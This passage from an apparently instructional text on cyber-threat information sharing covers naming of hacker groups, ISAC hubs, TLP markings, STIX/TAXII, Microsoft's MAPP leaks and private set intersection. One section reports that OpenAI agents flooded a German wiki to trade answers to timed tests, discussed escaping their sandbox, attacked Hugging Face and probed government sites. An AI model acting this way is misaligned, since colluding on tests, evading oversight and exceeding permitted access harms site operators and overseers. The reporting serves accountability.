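| Russian foreign intelligence | Midnight Blizzard | Cozy Bear | APT29 |
| Chinese state, through contractors | Brass Typhoon | Wicked Panda | APT41 |

Marketing explains part of this, but the companies also have different evidence. Each sees attacks on its own customers and clusters those that look related. Microsoft may see one group where CrowdStrike sees two, if CrowdStrike has customers in a country where half the attackers use different tools. If Birch receives a report about Voodoo Bear and another about Seashell Blizzard, it may prepare for two enemies. It may also mistake two companies' descriptions of the same evidence for independent confirmation.

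In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a joint guide that matches their names for the same groups. They said that their analysts had already matched names for more than 80 groups, and that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 would contribute. Every company kept its own names. The guide helps Birch translate the group names in its mail, but it can't settle a disagreement about where one group ends and another begins.

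Many of the names also imply which country is responsible. Microsoft uses "Blizzard" for Russian state groups and "Typhoon" for Chinese ones, and CrowdStrike uses "Bear" and "Panda" in the same way. If Alder forwards an alert about "Voodoo Bear", it has told Birch that Russia is responsible, whether or not Alder's lawyers have approved the claim. Microsoft and Mandiant also give temporary, numbered labels to clusters of activity they can't yet identify. A hub could use such labels so that members can discuss the same attacks without taking a position on who sponsored them.

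### The agents on DseWiki

In 2026 investigators had to answer the same questions about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone may edit, had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Then agents began to use it as a message board, mainly to exchange answers to timed research tasks.

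Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents started posting links on DseWiki on 24 May, and that a human moderator began removing the links on 2 June. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on 4 September under the name Nightingale Collective. News outlets' totals ranged from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because some counted edits and others counted messages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave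 themselves 3,700 different names.

The researchers had strong evidence that the authors were agents. They wrote at superhuman speed, called one another agents and concentrated on the kind of question that AI companies set in tests. The evidence that they belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which reproduces the original Reuters story, describes three clues:

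| Clue | Why it pointed to OpenAI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Names | About half suggested a link, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone who edited the wiki could choose such a name |
| Network | Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses | So do a great many other Azure customers |
| Visits | OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the obscure site | They might have been investigating someone else's agents |

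The visits were probably the strongest evidence of the three. A hoaxer could choose a name and rent a server on Azure, but would have found it harder to bring OpenAI's staff to a forgotten German wiki before anyone had written about it. The Reuters story places the visits after the episode, which would fit OpenAI investigating any company's agents. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI arrived. If that order is right, it suggests that the visitors' employer could switch the agents off.

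Reuters also had sources that the researchers lacked. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was limited to what the agents had posted. Only OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning. According to Ars Technica, the researchers called their identification of OpenAI an educated guess.

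Von Arx told Reuters it was "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this." OpenAI was responsible for agents it had set to work, but if she is right, nobody there had told them to take over a wiki.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it a copy. Its spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned about them, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI did dispute the view of Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London that the agents' tampering with the site was a hacking attempt.

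A day later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement on X, it called the episode the "wiki incident" and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports. But it didn't comment on the researchers' detailed account, according to 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, a Bulgarian report based on the German news agency DPA. Nor did it say what it had known or when. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't give the date, which might have helped show when OpenAI knew.

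OpenAI confirmed that it ran the agents, but accounts of its internal inquiry conflict. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". It added that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on that attack.

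Willison calls the denial specific and quite narrow. It covers only the lawyers and "the incident", while the sources also described resistance from other people and resistance to a wider inquiry. Both accounts could therefore be partly true. Four sources are better than one, but readers can't tell whether the four witnessed the same conversations or heard about them from one another, so the dispute remains open.

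Other investigators soon reported the same agents on more sites. The Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Many had searched other sites for strings of data that appeared on DseWiki at about the same time, for similar usernames, or for the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. An identical long string is much better evidence than a shared topic, since two companies could test their agents on similar statistics. The investigators' totals differed, and Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to counted more than ten sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* was more cautious about a wider set of finds by volunteers, reporting that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a company.

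Researchers can also attribute activity to different agents within one company. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers believed the wiki agents were separate from those that had attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the others were meant to work in isolation.

A cryptographic signature would be far better evidence than a username. Willison noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent signs its requests to websites. The sender computes the signature with a secret key and a website can check it with the matching public key, so an impostor would have to steal the secret key. But a developer's test agents might send unsigned requests, so the lack of a signature doesn't clear the developer.

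In June, the people who maintained the wikis needed to know that the flood came from automated agents and whom to ask to stop it. A debate about attribution was of little use to them. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, at first told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He received an unsigned email about the incident a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. OpenAI could have warned him privately weeks earlier, even if it wasn't ready to make a public statement.

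### A case without a firm answer

Transluce, a research laboratory in San Francisco, was more reserved about an incident in Canada. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, agents sent 899 search requests to Library and Archives Canada's website. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that the searches concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and that 13 of them probed the site for weaknesses. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September and published its findings two days later. Canada's cyber security centre said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

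Transluce wrote that the agents' tactics were consistent with activity from about the same time that it had attributed to OpenAI, but added, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI" (quoted in Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*). Five days earlier, it had been more definite about a failed attempt on a US Education Department website, saying that those agents appeared to originate from OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

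The caution about Canada was reasonable. Similar tactics are evidence that the agents came from the same developer, but perhaps only weak evidence, because agents from different developers may try the same simple things when a search fails. Canadian officials could also use Transluce's wording to check their logs and to identify which company to ask.

Several organizations hold evidence that could settle who was responsible. A Portuguese web archive had captured the requests, the Canadian government has its own server records, and OpenAI knows what its agents were doing on those two days. OpenAI told Reuters that it knew of reports that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites, which is not an admission that the reports are true. It had given Canadian officials an initial briefing and was still reviewing the findings. The Associated Press timeline, which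 runs to late October, contains no firmer answer.

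## Choosing a channel, its members and its handling rules

Suppose Alder decides to pass on the server's address but keep its suspicions about the culprit to itself. Its security chief could phone her counterpart at Birch, or send the address to a hub run by the banks or to one run by the government. If she also wanted to warn people about the flaw in the remote-access software, she could tell its maker, which might have a programme for alerting selected security companies before releasing a fix.

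| | Direct exchange | Hub run by members | Hub run by government | Vendor programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw report | The two parties | The hub's staff, and members if the sender agrees | Officials, and members if the rules allow | The vendor, which decides what partners see |
| Who can punish misuse | Either party, by suing or ending the exchange | The hub, by suspending or expelling a member | The agency, by excluding a member | The vendor, by removing a partner or suing |
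| Who pays | Each party pays its own staff | Members, through fees | Taxpayers | The vendor |
| What happens if the operator fails | There is no operator, but the exchange may end when one person changes jobs | Members lose staff and records but can hire a new operator | Members wait for the government or start their own hub | Partners lose the warnings, and nobody else can supply them |

A telephone call is the fastest of these and exposes Alder to the fewest people, but direct exchange becomes unmanageable as the group grows. Eight companies need 28 relationships, one for each pair, and a hundred companies need 4,950. The sender also has to know whom to call. T-Mobile, for example, found SIM boxes on its network. Criminals use these devices to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the server controlling a SIM box may be on another carrier's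 network. If T-Mobile doesn't know which one, it has to ask every carrier.

### Who runs the hub, and who pays for it

Alder and Birch would probably join the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that the industry founded in 1999. It has thousands of member institutions in more than 70 countries, and larger ones pay higher fees. Members can submit reports under their own names or anonymously. A bank may still hesitate to describe its worst weakness to so many readers, and in 2016 eight of the largest American banks set up a separate centre for risks to the whole financial system. A hub controlled by its members can also be compromised. In 2018 an attacker took over an FS-ISAC employee's email account and used it to send fraudulent messages to members.

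American telecom companies have long used a government hub, the National Coordinating Center for Communications (also called the Communications ISAC), which dates from 1984 and is part of CISA. In May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced a private alternative, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). The companies' chief information security officers make up its board, and no government agency takes part in its discussions.

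Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had held back in the government's hub because they reviewed messages more carefully when officials would read them. He said they had left out activity that looked minor but turned out to be part of larger campaigns, and that in a private hub they could be "a little more raw and early". AT&T's Rich Baich, who chairs the private hub's board, gave a different reason in IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*. He said the government's hub has a broad remit and the carriers wanted one devoted to cyber threats. Both men are founders who were interviewed before the new hub's expected start in June, so their comments express hopes and are not evidence that members now share more.

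The carriers will stay in the Communications ISAC, partly because it also covers physical hazards. They plan to pass useful findings on to the government, but officials will see only what the companies select. Small carriers have also suffered ransomware attacks, but they are outside the founding group. Clancy acknowledged that the hub won't be fully effective until it has more members. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) mentions neither fees nor penalties for misusing information, so a small carrier should ask about both before it joins.

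The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, began to charge fees after it lost its federal funding in 2025, which shows the risk of relying on one funder. A non-profit, the Center for Internet Security, runs the hub, and federal money had let members join for free for more than 20 years. The government cancelled part of the funding in March 2025. The rest ended on 30 September, when CISA's agreement with the non-profit expired and the agency turned to supporting local governments directly, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025).

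Eight months later, membership had fallen by about 70%, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, Cybersecurity Dive reports. More than half of the remaining members belonged because their state had bought membership for all its localities. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost access too. Kentucky, by contrast, left because it concluded that membership wasn't worth the price. The Center for Internet Security had spent about $1 million a month supporting the hub in 2025 and still subsidised 254 of the 1,592 members with the smallest budgets.

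Its chief executive, John Gilligan, said the hub's threat information was as good as before. That is plausible, because the hub still received data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. But good reports don't help the roughly 13,000 organisations that no longer receive them. A hub can keep most of its data after losing most of its readers if the members with the most equipment stay.

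### One report's route through a hub

Alder logs in to the hub's website on Tuesday and submits the server's address, the file's fingerprint, the email's subject line and two sentences on how the group got in. It asks the hub to withhold its name from the other members, though the hub's staff can still see which account sent the report.

An analyst removes Alder's name from the report, then looks for less obvious clues. The email's technical header may contain the clerk's address, and a screenshot may show the bank's logo. The exact time of the theft could also identify Alder to anyone who has heard about an outage there. The analyst keeps Alder's contact details in a separate file in case she has questions.

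She then checks whether blocking the address would also cut off an innocent business, such as the florist. She searches earlier reports for the same file and finds that another member submitted it on Monday with a second address. Because she knows who sent each report, she can tell members that two banks have seen the file.

The report also needs a marking that tells readers how far they may pass it on. Most hubs use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains. Its current version has four colours or levels, one of which has a stricter variant:

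| Marking | Who may receive the information | What Alder might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the meeting or conversation | How the group got past Alder's payment controls |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The remote-access product that Alder runs |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | The group's methods |
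| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The server's address |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to watch for false invoices |

The sender chooses the marking, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask. If Alder marked everything RED, Birch's security chief couldn't give her engineers the address, so Alder should mark each part separately. It should also say whether an outside contractor who runs a member's firewall may see the AMBER parts.

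TLP markings are not government classifications, have no legal force of their own and don't encrypt anything. If Birch posts an AMBER report online, the hub can punish Birch only if the membership agreement makes the markings binding. Markings can loosen with time. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, the Multi-State ISAC offers non-members a free feed that includes indicators once marked AMBER that it no longer sees in members' cases. It also gives non-members its analysts' reports, with restricted material removed, about two weeks after members get them. A town that can't afford the fee may therefore learn about an address after the attackers have abandoned it.

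If the hub emails the finished report, somebody at each bank has to copy the address into a firewall. Two standards automate this. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for describing threats. An "indicator" object holds a pattern to search for, in this case the address, and the date from which it is valid. A "malware" object describes the malicious program, and a "relationship" object records that the indicator points to the program. Each object can carry its own TLP marking. The field for the creator's identity is optional, so the hub can leave Alder out or name itself.

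TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) covers delivery. The hub puts the objects in a collection on its server. Every few minutes, Birch's software checks the server over an encrypted web connection for anything added since its last request. Birch's firewall can then block the address before anyone at the bank has read the report.

The two standards solve incompatible formats, but they include no check that the information is true. If the analyst is wrong about the florist, the mistake also reaches every member's firewall within minutes. The creator of a STIX object can mark it as revoked, but this helps only if the recipients' software removes the block.

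Birch finds the invoice in a dozen inboxes and returns a "sighting", a STIX object that records what it saw and how often. The analyst can then tell Alder that the warning helped find more of the group's emails, without saying where. If the florist complains, the analyst can withdraw the address and notify everyone who received it.

### Guessing who sent an anonymous report

Removing the sender's name offers little protection in a hub with few members. Suppose one of C2 ISAC's eight founders submits an anonymous report about an intruder in the equipment that cable companies use to connect homes. Comcast knows it didn't send the report, and the only other cable companies among the founders are Charter and Cox, so it has a 50% chance of guessing the sender. Charter agreed in 2025 to buy Cox, and a merger would leave Comcast with one candidate.

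The same reasoning works for a hub of any size. In a hub of n members, a member reading a report can rule itself out, which leaves n − 1 possible senders. If a detail in the report fits a fraction f of them, about (n − 1) × f remain. In a hub of 5,000 banks, a detail that fits one bank in a hundred leaves about 50 candidates. A second, unrelated detail that fits one in ten leaves about five. Even a large hub can expose a sender if its analysts leave two or three unusual details in a report.

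A small hub does better to let members sign their reports, and to rely on contracts and personal trust, than to try to hide who sent them. Its members can get to know one another well enough for this to work, which the thousands of institutions in FS-ISAC can't. To hide the source, the hub could withhold any detail that fits fewer than, say, five members, but in C2 ISAC this rule would remove all mention of cable equipment, which is what the other cable companies most need to know about. The hub could instead wait for a second report and publish the two together, but the attackers might strike in the meantime.

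### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They can then attack customers who haven't installed the update. Security companies used to make the same comparison so that their products could block the attacks, but they were often slower than the attackers.

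Microsoft started its Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give security software companies a head start in protecting customers against flaws in Microsoft products. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme, explained that partners received a technical description of each flaw and step-by-step instructions for detecting attempts to exploit it. They might also receive a proof-of-concept file, which triggers the flaw without doing anything malicious, so that they could test their products. Partners paid nothing, but they signed a non-disclosure agreement and promised not to release their protections before Microsoft released the fix. Van Horenbeeck acknowledged that a partner could misuse the information, but said Microsoft limited the danger by sending it only shortly before the fix.

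In March 2012 somebody published code that used a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature to crash computers. Microsoft had released a fix two days before it noticed the code, so the code endangered only customers who hadn't yet installed the fix. Microsoft's post *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) acknowledged that details of the code appeared to match what partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers that Microsoft's own response team used.

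In May 2012, Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) that it had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the company had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. A vendor can make such leaks easier to trace by giving each partner a slightly different file, so that a leaked copy can be matched to the partner that received it.

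A more serious case began in May 2025, when a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft sent notices to MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, and released a fix on 8 July. But the security company Check Point had already seen the first attempted attacks on 7 July, against a major Western government, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports. The attackers then found a way round the fix, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one. Victims included hospitals and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

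Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. On 25 July Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was investigating whether MAPP had leaked. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys software flaws from researchers, called misuse by a MAPP member the "likeliest scenario". He may be right, but his organisation had an interest in directing suspicion elsewhere, because it had run the contest at which the researcher demonstrated the SharePoint attack and so had known about the flaw even earlier.

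Microsoft sent the notices 14 days, five days and one day before the fix, and MAPP gave more trusted partners earlier access. Anyone who first heard about the flaw on 7 July would have had only hours to build an attack and use it against a government. If a partner leaked the flaw, it was probably one that had received an earlier notice. But the attackers might also have discovered the flaw themselves or stolen it from the researcher or from Microsoft. ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to support SharePoint. The flaw could have leaked that way too, but the report isn't evidence that it did.

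| Case | What was shown | What remained suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2012 | The published code closely matched MAPP material, and Microsoft found that DPTech had broken its agreement | Whether DPTech leaked on purpose, and who published the code |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Attacks began after MAPP partners had received notices and before the fix, and Microsoft blamed groups in China | Whether any partner leaked the flaw, and if so which one |

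Microsoft limited access anyway in July 2025 for partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (20 August 2025). China is the main example. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these partners would get written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code.

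Microsoft now gives them general information six hours before it releases a fix. Partners without such a duty can get fuller guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record. A few join an invitation-only group that tests the guidance. All partners must report after 10 days on how useful the information was, and after 30 days on which flaws they protected customers against. Microsoft can suspend or expel those that fall short.

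The restriction may leave customers of Chinese security companies, including foreign businesses in China, with weaker protection on the day Microsoft releases a fix. It also punishes companies that may have done nothing wrong. But expulsion works only after a leak, and only if Microsoft can find the leaker, which it publicly claimed to have done in 2012 but not in 2025. A limit based on a partner's legal duties reduces the damage from future leaks even if Microsoft can't prove who caused an earlier one.

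### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required the makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The ministry passes the reports to the police ministry's cybersecurity centre and to China's national emergency response team. The government can therefore learn about a flaw long before the manufacturer can fix it. Western researchers have argued that the reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which could use them for attacks.

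The two-day duty applies to makers, so it doesn't clearly cover a Chinese security company that hears from Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. But the ministry seems to expect more than the text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that programs around the world use to log their activity. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as researchers normally do. The next month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a company could hardly refuse if the intelligence service asked for its MAPP notices.

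Under these conditions, a non-disclosure agreement offers less protection, because even an honest Chinese partner could have to choose between breaking its contract with Microsoft and defying its government. The timing of a notice therefore matters more than the partner's promises. Suppose the two-day deadline did apply to a MAPP partner. If it received a notice five days before the fix, it would have to tell the government at least three days before customers could protect themselves. If it received the notice six hours before the fix and used the full two days, it would report 42 hours after the fix came out. It could still report immediately, but the government would then have less than six hours before the fix and no proof-of-concept code to work from.

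The regulations also forbid anyone to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If Birch were a Chinese bank and found the flaw in the remote-access software before Alder did, it could tell the American company that makes the software but not Alder or an international hub. Alder would then be warning Birch about unpublished flaws, but Birch could not legally warn Alder in return.

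Like China, the EU requires manufacturers to report flaws quickly, but its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires this only for flaws that attackers are already using. A company that shares an unpublished flaw with a foreign partner should ask whether the partner's law requires a report before or after the fix, and which agencies can read that report.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

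In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about the incident. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports, with the FAA still paying. NASA could study the reports but had no power to punish pilots, and it didn't compete with airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), as the programme is known, has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

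A pilot puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the report. NASA's analysts read the report and may call her with questions. They then send the strip back to her, stamped with the date, and remove anything in the report that could identify her, her airline or anyone else involved. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or the airport. The cleaned report can go into a database that anyone can search.

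The returned strip also gives the pilot limited immunity. If the FAA discovers her mistake from another source, such as radar records, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she broke the rule by accident, sent the report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

The promise doesn't cover accidents, crimes or mistakes that show a pilot is unqualified. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached, so a pilot who has damaged an aircraft should talk to a lawyer before writing to NASA.

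Banks have no equivalent protection. Even under the 2015 Act, a supervisor that finds weak controls in an inspection can penalise Alder in full. An aviation-style rule would protect Alder from a fine if it reported an honest mistake within 10 days. Congress or the bank supervisors would still have to decide whether a $4 million theft counts as a near miss or an accident. If they followed aviation practice, they would probably call it an accident, and Alder would get no protection for the report that Birch most needs.

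Pilots who report to ASRS are also easier to keep anonymous than banks. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so once NASA has removed the date and flight number, a report about a misread instruction could have come from almost any of them. A bank that lost $4 million through its payment system is much easier to recognise. NASA also doesn't keep the pilot's name, so it can't call her later with another question. That matters little for a confusing instruction, which will still be confusing next month. It would matter more to a bank hub. If the hub had discarded Alder's name, it couldn't call on Thursday to ask whether the group had moved to a new server.

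## Finding common threats without revealing the underlying data

A hub can remove Alder's name from a report, but its analysts still read what Alder sends. Alder may accept that for one malicious address. It is less likely to hand over its full connection logs, which also show its customers, suppliers and law firms. Yet comparing its logs with another bank's could help both, because an address that contacted both banks on the same night deserves a closer look even if neither had found it suspicious.

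### Why hashing the addresses fails

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The banks might hash every address in their logs and exchange the hashes. Identical addresses produce identical hashes, so each bank could see the matches and, in theory, nothing else.

But Birch can recover Alder's addresses without running the function backwards, by hashing every possible address and looking up each of Alder's hashes in the resulting table. An address in the older and still common IPv4 format is a 32-bit number, so only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, exist. At a billion hashes a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, hashing them all takes about four seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from building the table, but Birch could still build it, because it needs the key to make its own hashes comparable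 with Alder's. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, point out that guessing also defeats Bloom filters, which summarise a list compactly and which other researchers had proposed for this purpose.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists share without showing each other the rest. One version adapts the 1976 Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each party disguises its items by raising them to a secret power. An item disguised by both parties ends up with the same value whichever party goes first, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ.

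A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose that after hashing, party A holds {2, 3} and party B holds {3, 4}. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A disguises its items and sends them to B | 2³ = 8; 3³ = 27, remainder 4 | {8, 4} |
| B applies its own exponent and returns them in the same order | 8⁵ gives 16; 4⁵ gives 12 | {16, 12} |
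| B disguises its own items and sends them to A | 3⁵ gives 13; 4⁵ gives 12 | {13, 12} |
| A applies its exponent to B's items | 13³ gives 12; 12³ gives 3 | {12, 3} |

A compares {16, 12} with {12, 3} and finds 12 in both. In the list that B returned, 12 is in second place, so it comes from A's second item, 3. A now knows that B also holds 3, and can tell B. (B's disguised list also contains a 12, but that number carries only B's exponent, so A can't compare it with the others.)

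With numbers this small, Alder could find Birch's exponent by trying all 22 possibilities. Real systems use groups so large that no computer could try every exponent. Birch can still hash every IPv4 address, but it can't build a useful table without Alder's exponent. Each bank still learns how long the other's list is.

The method finds only information that both parties already have. On Tuesday morning, nobody at Birch has opened the false invoice yet, so Birch's network has never contacted the group's server and the server's address isn't in Birch's logs. The banks would find a match on the invoice's sender, which is in both mail logs, but Alder would then have to tell Birch the server's address in the ordinary way.

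### Choosing partners and predicting attacks

A company may want to know whether a partnership is worthwhile before it reveals any matches. A variant of private set intersection discloses only how many items two lists share. Freudiger and colleagues tested whether this count is a good guide to a partnership's value. They obtained two months of logs from DShield, which collects records of suspicious connections from volunteers. After discarding contributors with very little data, they had about 2 billion records from 188,522 organisations.

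The experiment had 100 trials. Each trial took 100 organisations at random, scored all 4,950 possible pairs and let the 50 best pairs share. Partners exchanged only their records of addresses that had attacked both. A forecasting formula then used the last five days of records, giving most weight to the latest, to predict which addresses would attack each organisation the next day. The exchange helps even though both partners already know the addresses. If an address last attacked Alder on Monday but attacked Birch on Thursday, Birch's record gives Alder more reason to expect an attack on Friday.

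| How the researchers scored a pair | Average gain in correct predictions among those who shared | Organisations with a partner, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of addresses in common | 105% | About 19 |
| Common addresses as a fraction of all addresses on either list | 58% | About 30 |
| Two statistical measures of similarity | 37% and 39% | About 18 |

The simple count did best because it favoured partners with more data. Suppose Alder has 200 addresses on its list. Birch has 1,000, of which 100 are also on Alder's, and a small credit union has 80, of which 60 are. Birch ranks higher by the count, but the credit union ranks higher by the fraction, at 60/220 against 100/1,100, even though it probably has less new information for Alder.

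Sharing records of common attackers improved predictions almost as much as sharing everything. When partners were chosen by the simple count, sharing only these records increased wrong predictions by 4%, compared with 55% for sharing everything. The encryption is also fast. Freudiger and colleagues timed it separately and estimated that an organisation with 200 addresses could compare counts with 99 others in about 54 seconds.

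*On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro, 2018) later replicated the system and found that collaboration predicted more attacks but also produced many false positives, which made overall accuracy poor. Blocking every predicted address would probably cut off some of a bank's customers, so the bank should watch those addresses instead.

### Comparing the logs of many institutions

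CANARIE, an internet provider for more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions, already looks for outside addresses that contact several of them within a short time. The 106 institutions in its intrusion-detection programme send it readable logs. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) proposes a way to run the same search without letting CANARIE read the logs.

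Suppose the institutions want to find addresses that at least three of them have seen. They agree on a secret key and keep it from CANARIE. Each institution uses the key and an address to compute a parabola through the origin, so institutions that have seen the same address get the same parabola. Each then sends CANARIE a different point on it. CANARIE learns nothing from two points, because some parabola through the origin fits almost any pair. But three points from different addresses would almost never lie on the same parabola through the origin. When three points do, CANARIE notifies the institutions that sent them, and each knows which of its own addresses produced its point.

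Arpaci and colleagues tested this on a week of logs from 54 institutions. An hour's logs took 170 seconds to process on average and 438 at most, whereas the best earlier method would have needed days. The weakness is that any one institution could give the key to CANARIE, which could then calculate the points for all 4.3 billion addresses and read the logs. A slower version protects against this by dividing the key among several holders.

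### Adding up secret figures

Sometimes the banks need a total rather than a list of matches. Alder would like to know how much the average bank loses to theft so that it can decide what to spend on security. Secure multi-party computation lets a group calculate such a result while each member keeps its own figure secret.

Suppose Alder lost $4 million, Birch $1 million and a third bank, Cedar, $7 million. Each bank picks three random-looking numbers whose sum, ignoring the hundreds, equals its loss in millions of dollars. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other banks.

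| | Part for Alder | Part for Birch | Part for Cedar | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's loss | 37 | 85 | 82 | 4 |
| Birch's loss | 50 | 13 | 38 | 1 |
| Cedar's loss | 61 | 22 | 24 | 7 |
| What each bank announces | 48 | 20 | 44 | 12 |

Each bank adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums give a total of $12 million, an average of $4 million per bank. Alder has seen only a 50 from Birch and a 61 from Cedar, and these numbers don't reveal either bank's loss.

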